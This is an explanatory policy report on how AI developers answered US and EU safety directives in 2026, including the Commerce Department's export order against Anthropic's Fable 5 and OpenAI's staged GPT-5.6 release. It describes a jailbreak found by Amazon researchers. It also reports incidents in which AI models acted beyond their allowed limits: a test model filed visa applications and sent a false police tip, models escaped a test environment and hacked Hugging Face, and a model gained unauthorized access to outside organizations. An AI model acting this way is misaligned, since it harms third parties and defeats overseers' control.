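# How AI developers respond to government safety directives and coordinate on safety norms

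## What forms do government safety instructions take, and how can a developer respond?

Governments tell the companies that build advanced AI systems to make those systems safer. These instructions can be laws, orders to a single company, contract terms, requests, or promises that company heads sign beside a president. A company may obey one instruction within hours and decline another. A directive is any such instruction, whether or not it is legally binding. An order is a directive that the company must legally obey, and a request is one that it may legally decline, though the government may back it with a threat.

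In the United States, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make AI companies report their safety test results, and President Trump scrapped the requirement (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). The Trump administration then relied mostly on voluntary arrangements until June 2026, when it abruptly used export law to make Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models.

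### The companies, the public bodies and some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer (or lab) is a company that trains such models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, makes Claude, and its strongest models are Fable and Mythos. Google makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for models that anyone could download, and Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Amazon and Microsoft matter here mainly as investors in the other labs and owners of the data centers those labs use. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the leading Chinese developers.

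Among government bodies, the US Commerce Department appears most often. Its Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models on an operating budget of $15 million; the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year, Axios reported. The Department of War (the Pentagon) buys AI for the military. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service, runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has dealt with developers on the president's behalf since October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. US states pass and enforce their own AI laws. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation but has no power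 to block them. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates chatbots.

Much of the dispute between these bodies and the developers concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. One common defense is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Setting a classifier to block more also produces more false positives, or harmless requests that get blocked, and customers will complain. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that many users already found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and that it suspected no developer could yet make a model fully proof against jailbreaks. If that is right, an instruction to "fix the jailbreak"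 is hard to carry out. Someone must also decide how serious a jailbreak has to be before it counts, and in June 2026 government and industry had no agreed scale for this.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and for acting on the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Developers first wrote these documents voluntarily, and California's 2025 law on frontier models then required the largest developers to publish one.

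### Six instruments, from statute to pledge

A statute has the most legal force and binds every developer it covers. A regulator or attorney general enforces it, usually by fining developers that don't comply. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026).

A binding order rests on a statute but can apply to a single company immediately. The clearest American example is the "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security tells a company that it now needs a license to export something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau does this without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. A company that ignores the letter risks criminal and civil penalties, according to the security news site HEAL Security. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic took this form. *Is Access to Fable an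 Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, casts doubt on whether a foreigner's chat with a model counts as an export at all, but a developer must obey even a legally doubtful order unless a court intervenes.

A code of practice accompanies a statute and gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with it. The European Commission oversees one under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

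A condition in a government contract applies only to firms that want the government's business. The buying agency sets the condition, and a developer that refuses it loses the sale. In July 2025, for instance, President Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases." The harm to a developer can extend beyond the lost sale. In February 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use Claude, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Just Security mentions in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

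A request has no legal penalty behind it, and any public body can make one. The main American example is in an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, which binds federal agencies but only asks things of developers. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form," a fair qualification because refusing a request can lead to an order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar,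 says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak or pull the model, and sent the export letter after Anthropic refused.

The last form is the signed pledge, or voluntary commitment, a public promise to a government with no legal penalty for breaking it. Seven companies gave one to the Biden White House in July 2023, and sixteen signed another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, who has called it "morally binding," as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A developer that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps a harsher form of government instruction next time.

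Some directives are hard to place on this scale. In October 2026 Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm, a process they called "not optional." They did not explain how they would enforce this or what the penalties would be, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Their statement referred to the accord that the companies had signed. Six days later the task force held its first official meeting and discussed no new laws or rules. To encourage reporting, it has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to the software firm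 Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The directive is worded as an order, but its visible legal basis is closer to a pledge, so a developer has to guess which of the two it is.

### Eight responses and five strategies

A developer can comply, do more than the government asked, comply under protest, comply in part, negotiate, withdraw the product, sue or refuse. *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), by the management scholar Christine Oliver, offers a way to group such choices. Oliver asked when organizations resist outside pressure, while earlier scholars of institutions had mostly studied why they conform. She ranked five strategies from the most passive to the most active: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation.

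Acquiescence includes the first three responses on the list, and more than one can occur in a single case. The June letter barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models. Anthropic cut off everyone, which was more than the government had asked, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. It also obeyed under protest, publicly disputing the government's reasons as it shut the models down.

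Compromise means meeting a demand partway or bargaining over it. OpenAI negotiated with the government before it released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026. Partial compliance is harder to identify. In the October affair, the task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency" toward the public as well as the bodies affected. That evening, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents, including a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, but left out the details of the other government agencies involved. Readers could see the report as partial compliance or as the first part of a fuller disclosure.

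A developer practices avoidance when it arranges its affairs so that a demand no longer applies to it. It can do this openly by withdrawing a product. Before Chinese rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba were reportedly removing the features that let users build and chat with such companions. A developer can also avoid a demand less visibly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision," conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law. It sorts the possibilities under the EU AI Act into three tiers: a firm may stay outside the Act's scope, use one of its exemptions, or steer its system or itself into a category with lighter duties. The paper describes what firms could do and does not count how many have done it.

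A developer can defy a directive by refusing to comply or by suing. A lawsuit goes through approved channels, and a company can obey a rule while fighting it in court. xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. A company that didn't receive the directive can also file a challenge, as Legion Legaltech did eleven days after the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic.

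Manipulation, Oliver's fifth strategy, has no counterpart among the eight responses because it works on the demand itself. President Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June executive order on May 21. He put it off, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The sequence does not prove that the calls changed the text. It does show why a record of who complied can mislead, since a developer may comply easily with a rule that it helped to soften. (The label is harsher than the conduct, which is mostly ordinary lobbying.)

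### What predicts the choice

Oliver named five factors that should predict how an organization responds to pressure: why the pressure exists, who exerts it, what they require, how they enforce it, and in what setting. An AI developer can apply these factors by asking questions like the following.

1. What does the developer lose by refusing? Oliver expected more compliance where conforming improves a firm's reputation or its finances, and where the law can punish it for holding out.
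2. How dependent is it on the body that asks? A lab that needs export licenses or military contracts has less room to resist than one that needs neither.
3. Is anybody else asking for the opposite? Customers may want fewer blocked requests while an agency wants more. Conflicting demands make full compliance with all of them impossible.
4. Does the demand cut against the firm's own goals, or take decisions out of its hands? Either should raise resistance.
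5. Have rivals already done it? A practice that has spread through an industry, especially one whose firms are closely connected, becomes awkward to reject.
6. How clear is the demand? This one adapts Oliver, who wrote about uncertainty in an organization's surroundings and thought it would push firms to conform and to copy one another. A vague demand could have the reverse effect, because it lets a developer choose the reading that suits it.

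Accounts of Oliver's theory disagree about how firms respond to legal coercion. The blog post *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022) says she predicts compliance, while *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) says she predicts resistance. The first reading fits the theory better, since in it firms give way when resisting would hurt them more. If Sacks's account is accurate, that reading also fits the June episode, in which Anthropic declined a request and then obeyed an order about the same problem within hours, though this is a single, disputed case.

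There is little direct evidence on how well the theory works for AI companies. Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American AI startups and found both compliance and resistance. The entrepreneurs thought well of privacy regulation, which matched their values, but were more divided over the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical AI. This suggests that the fourth question matters. But these were early-stage firms, many short of money, and a lab with hundreds of millions of users has far more bargaining power.

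The interviews also showed that entrepreneurs marketed their products with claims about AI that they privately disdained. Organization scholars call this gap between words and actions decoupling. For a safety directive, it would mean announcing a policy and not carrying it out, which complicates any count of who complied. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) asked why some firms decouple while peers under the same pressure follow through, and argued that any explanation must consider both the firm's internal workings and its surroundings. Later theorists made a related addition to Oliver's model, which Gutiérrez Rincón reviews in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*. They argued that much depends on whether each side of a conflict has its own advocates within the organization. In an AI lab, for example, a directive may strengthen the safety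 researchers against the sales department, or the reverse. Gutiérrez Rincón adds that nobody had yet tested the complete model's predictive power, so the six questions are better used as a checklist than to predict how a developer will respond.

### Checking that the instructions match

Two developers rarely receive the same instruction, so comparing their responses requires checking each directive's legal force, its timing and the product it concerned. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received a binding letter about models already on sale, while OpenAI held talks about a model it had not yet released widely. A conclusion that OpenAI was more cooperative would largely reflect the difference between the two directives.

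Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has certain safeguards lifted and went to far fewer customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A demand to tighten safeguards would mean something different for each. The Commerce Department also does not publish its "is informed" letters, so a rival that appears to have received no order may have received one and kept quiet. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg later obtained the text.

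## How did Anthropic and OpenAI respond when Washington restricted their models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other. Anthropic received a binding order three days after its launch and took its models offline that evening. OpenAI received a request before its launch and agreed to begin with about 20 customers. Because the two companies received very different instructions, the record only partly supports the conclusion that Anthropic resisted and OpenAI cooperated.

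### The rules before the first launch

Both companies already let federal officials test their unreleased models under agreements made with the Biden administration about two years earlier. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The main concerns were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, and the new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also provide versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do, not just how reliably it refuses.

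Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, caused much of the alarm. Anthropic had shared it with a few partners in April but had not released it to the public.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, expanded the testing. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process, for which the NSA had to build a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework for early access, which lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered and work with officials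 to choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

The order places the government's window of up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners, although Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, describes it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

The order's bar on mandatory licensing applies only to what agencies build under Section 3, and a later clause preserves their powers under other laws. Companies also cannot enforce the order in court. So when the Commerce Department turned to export law ten days later, it arguably went against the spirit of the order but not its wording.

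### Anthropic: an order about foreigners, a shutdown for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on June 9. The same day it released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations worked with Anthropic's staff to try to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they spent thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak.

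The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not explain the national security concern in any detail. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

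The order did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. An account does not establish its owner's citizenship, and many businesses had built Claude into software that sends it requests automatically on behalf of staff of any nationality. Greenberg Traurig warned that such indirect use could also count as an export. Anthropic also had no time to resolve these problems. It says the order took effect immediately, while Quartz (2026) put the notice at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and kept its older ones, such as Opus 4.8, running.

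Anthropic criticized the reasoning behind the shutdown in the same post that announced it. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that holding every developer to that standard would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

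The evidence behind the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Amazon's researchers had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. It also reports that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

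If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability that they could get elsewhere, even from a Chinese developer. But these are Anthropic's own tests, and they show only whether the outputs in Amazon's report were unusual. Officials may have been worried about any way around Fable 5's safeguards, even one that had so far produced only harmless outputs. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and the safeguards keep that ability from the public.

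Anthropic responds that Amazon's jailbreak technique did not unlock anything dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which could serve attack or defense. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent. It calls these a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in the margin, or at worst ambiguous ones, but not clearly harmful ones. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique minor because it obtained only routine defensive work.

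Anthropic worked with the government on a fix anyway, training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 users who trigger it get a notice, and Opus 4.8 handles their request. The classifier also produces more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is odd given the order, because CAISI belongs to the department that sent the letter and the old safeguards were in place at the time.

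Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organizations. On June 30 it lifted the export controls, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

Along with the news, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers.
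- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify the government about them. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
- It will create teams for joint research on AI security and supply computing power for the government's own tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation. (It had already started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.)

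It is unclear how much of this Anthropic conceded under pressure. The company describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. It wanted the last item for its own reasons, because a common standard would also bind its rivals. None of the four items carries a stated penalty.

### OpenAI: a request before launch

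According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, and officials had been able to preview its capabilities. The White House's science policy office and the Office of the National Cyber Director then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

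The source said that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, a reason that didn't depend on anyone finding a flaw in the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

Altman told his staff about the plan that day. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," The Information reported. OpenAI would start with 20 partners, some of them using the model through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz. OpenAI's public post of June 26, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder, saying only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI described a process in which it supplied names and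 the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Altman's memo implies that this feedback could amount to a veto.

OpenAI objected too, though more quietly than Anthropic had. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default," because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI complied because it thought doing so was the surest way to get a broad release within weeks.

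In the same post, OpenAI also gave a safety reason for a phased release, writing that its risk thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, did not cross the critical threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and had added classifiers that can pause a risky answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Because the staged release had two explanations, an outsider can't tell how far OpenAI would have limited the launch without the request.

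Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that the models would go on general release two days later. A source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had approved the release. CAISI had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed that the administration had given approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

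The denial holds up well as a statement of law, since the June order authorizes no preclearance and the request carried no penalty. It is much less convincing as a description of what had happened. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman had told his employees that officials were approving customers one at a time. OpenAI also knew what the Commerce Department had done to its largest rival with a single letter less than two weeks before the request became public. Roytburg and Nolan quote critics who see licensing under another name. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that informal licensing had existed since Mythos, with no consistent rules.

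OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. In an interview that day, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, but he did not say what they were. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick," and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

### Did one resist and the other cooperate?

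| | Anthropic (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding export control order | Request with no legal penalty |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated reason | National security; the underlying concern was a reported jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source |
| Public stance | Obeyed, but disputed the evidence and the procedure | Agreed, but opposed the process as a lasting rule |
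| Length of delay | 19 days without Fable 5; 14 days before some US organizations regained Mythos 5 | 13 days of limited access before general release |
| What the company conceded | A new classifier, more false positives and four commitments | Names of early customers, further testing and "many changes" that it did not describe |

Anthropic lost products that customers were already using, while OpenAI kept a new product from most of its customers, so the two delays are not directly comparable even though they look similar. The 13 days may also understate OpenAI's delay, because the company might have launched earlier without officials' involvement.

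The best evidence that Anthropic resisted is David Sacks's account, in which the company refused a request before any letter went out. If Sacks is right, both companies received a request and only OpenAI agreed. Neither of Anthropic's two posts mentions such a request. In the first, Anthropic complains that the government had supplied only verbal evidence and calls the affair a misunderstanding.

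Even in Sacks's account, the government asked much more of Anthropic than of OpenAI. OpenAI had to hold back a product that almost nobody had yet. Anthropic would have had to either withdraw a product already in public use, over a finding it considered trivial, or promise a fix when it believed that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Refusing the request made to Anthropic would therefore take less defiance than refusing the one made to OpenAI.

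Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and cut off more people than the order required. Its criticism was sharper than OpenAI's, but it was responding to an order that arrived on a Friday evening without a detailed explanation, while OpenAI was responding to weeks of conversation. In principle, Anthropic accepted more government power than OpenAI did in its June statement. Anthropic endorsed a legal power to block unsafe releases, while OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process."

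Both companies were in contact with officials before their launches, so early contact does not explain why Anthropic received the harsher instruction either. OpenAI briefed the administration, while Anthropic spent weeks testing safeguards with the US government and says it had worked closely with officials on the approach behind the June 2 order.

The order of events probably explains more. By the time officials turned to GPT-5.6, they had seen how much disruption a recall causes, and OpenAI had seen what might follow a disagreement. On June 26, the government let a set of American organizations back into Mythos 5, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names the government had. Anthropic, under an order, and OpenAI, after a request, had ended up in almost the same position. Testing whether their attitudes really differ would require a case in which both received the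 same instruction at the same stage of a launch, which did not happen in June.

### Google, Meta and xAI

xAI signed its testing agreement in May, together with Google and Microsoft. The signature establishes that CAISI can test xAI's models before release. It does not reveal what any test found or whether xAI changed a model as a result.

Seven weeks after the May agreements, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials were urging Meta to share its models, as *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) also reported. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

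In late June, Meta had no agreement and faced only persuasion, while Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign, was under an export control order. Willingness to take part in testing evidently did not decide which company Washington restricted. Capability is a better guess, since the source who explained the GPT-5.6 request to Axios said this was what happened with models of that caliber.

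The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered was ready in early August, close to its 60-day deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It provides for tests of the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the administration did not publish the text. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers criticized the "ad-hoc" strategy, while technology companies proposed ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government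 that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon was the first major one after the framework to follow the summer's pattern. On September 30, Google gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and set no date for a public release (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*). It also gave the US government early access, which it described as voluntary. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukçuoğlu, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google's October safety report,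 *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers independent testing and a trusted access program called Fairwind. By December, Gemini 4 models were publicly available.

Within three months, Google had adopted the arrangement that OpenAI hoped would not become the default, and presented it as its own decision. Government pressure may not have been the reason. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April, before the government is known to have asked any company for a staged release, and a developer that fears misuse has its own reasons to start with a small release. But because the framework is still secret, outsiders cannot check how long the government had Argon before the partners did, or whether officials helped choose those partners, as they had for GPT-5.6.

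## Why do developers comply with the same AI law in different ways?

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 each apply the same text to every developer they cover. This makes developers' responses easier to compare than those of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, when the two companies received different instructions. Both laws leave the method of compliance largely to the developer. Some developers have declined the EU's preferred way of proving that they comply, and even those that accept the same rules have differed in how they define terms the rules leave undefined.

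### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Article 53 requires a company that offers one in the EU to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

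These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that for the first year, the Commission's AI Office could only engage informally with developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to compel them to comply.

Independent experts drafted the code of practice to turn the broad duties into specific steps, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes:

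- The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model.
- The copyright chapter helps a developer set up a policy that complies with EU copyright law.
- The safety and security chapter matters only for models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, assesses its models under it and reports the results to the AI Office.

A developer that signs the code gets a simpler way to prove compliance. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that it will trust them more because they are open about what they do. It also said that, at the start, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

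A developer that doesn't sign the code must tell the AI Office what it has done instead and explain how that satisfies the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Who signed, and do their reasons hold up?

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek aren't on the list.

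Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit. Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, for example, requires a signatory to decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, is devoted to how companies should interpret that commitment and what they should do first. But Meta doesn't escape the uncertainty by refusing to sign, because it must still obey the Act, which is vaguer than the code.

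Meta's release of downloadable models may have given it another motive, because a developer has little control over a model running on other people's computers. Under the safety chapter, signatories should keep monitoring their models after release, which is much easier for a company that runs the model itself. This can't be the whole explanation either, since the French developer Mistral also releases downloadable models and signed the whole code.

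xAI said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Its partial signature matches that position. It was also fairly cheap, because xAI had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework. Fear of copyright claims may have played a part, though OpenAI and Anthropic were also fighting major copyright lawsuits at the time and signed that chapter anyway.

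Some companies signed the code despite reservations about it or the Act. Google signed while warning that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Mistral signed in the same month that it joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act by two years. Anthropic was more supportive and already had the kind of safety framework the code requires. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell many other products under the Commission's supervision, so an easier relationship with the regulator is probably worth some extra paperwork to them.

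The Chinese companies' absence is harder to interpret. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and releasing a model under an open license doesn't remove the systemic-risk duties. These companies may see little value in the code or doubt that the EU would enforce the Act against them.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office can now escalate in three steps, according to Christoph. It can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and finally require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. If a developer offers commitments during this process, the Commission can make them binding. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would exceed €9 billion. The same maximum applies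 to a developer that withholds requested information or refuses access for an evaluation.

The EU kept this timetable while delaying other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems, which mostly concern how organizations use AI, moved to December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products moved to August 2028.

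The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

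Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In October she disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report on why. Over the summer, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, and the AI Office judged them insufficient. (The topics Virkkunen listed in October match those of August, so these may be the same requests.)

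By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether either company broke the Act. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it may not cover the Hugging Face hack, according to a summary of a New York Times investigation in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. OpenAI had put Sol on general release earlier in July, which may weaken any argument that the exemption applies.

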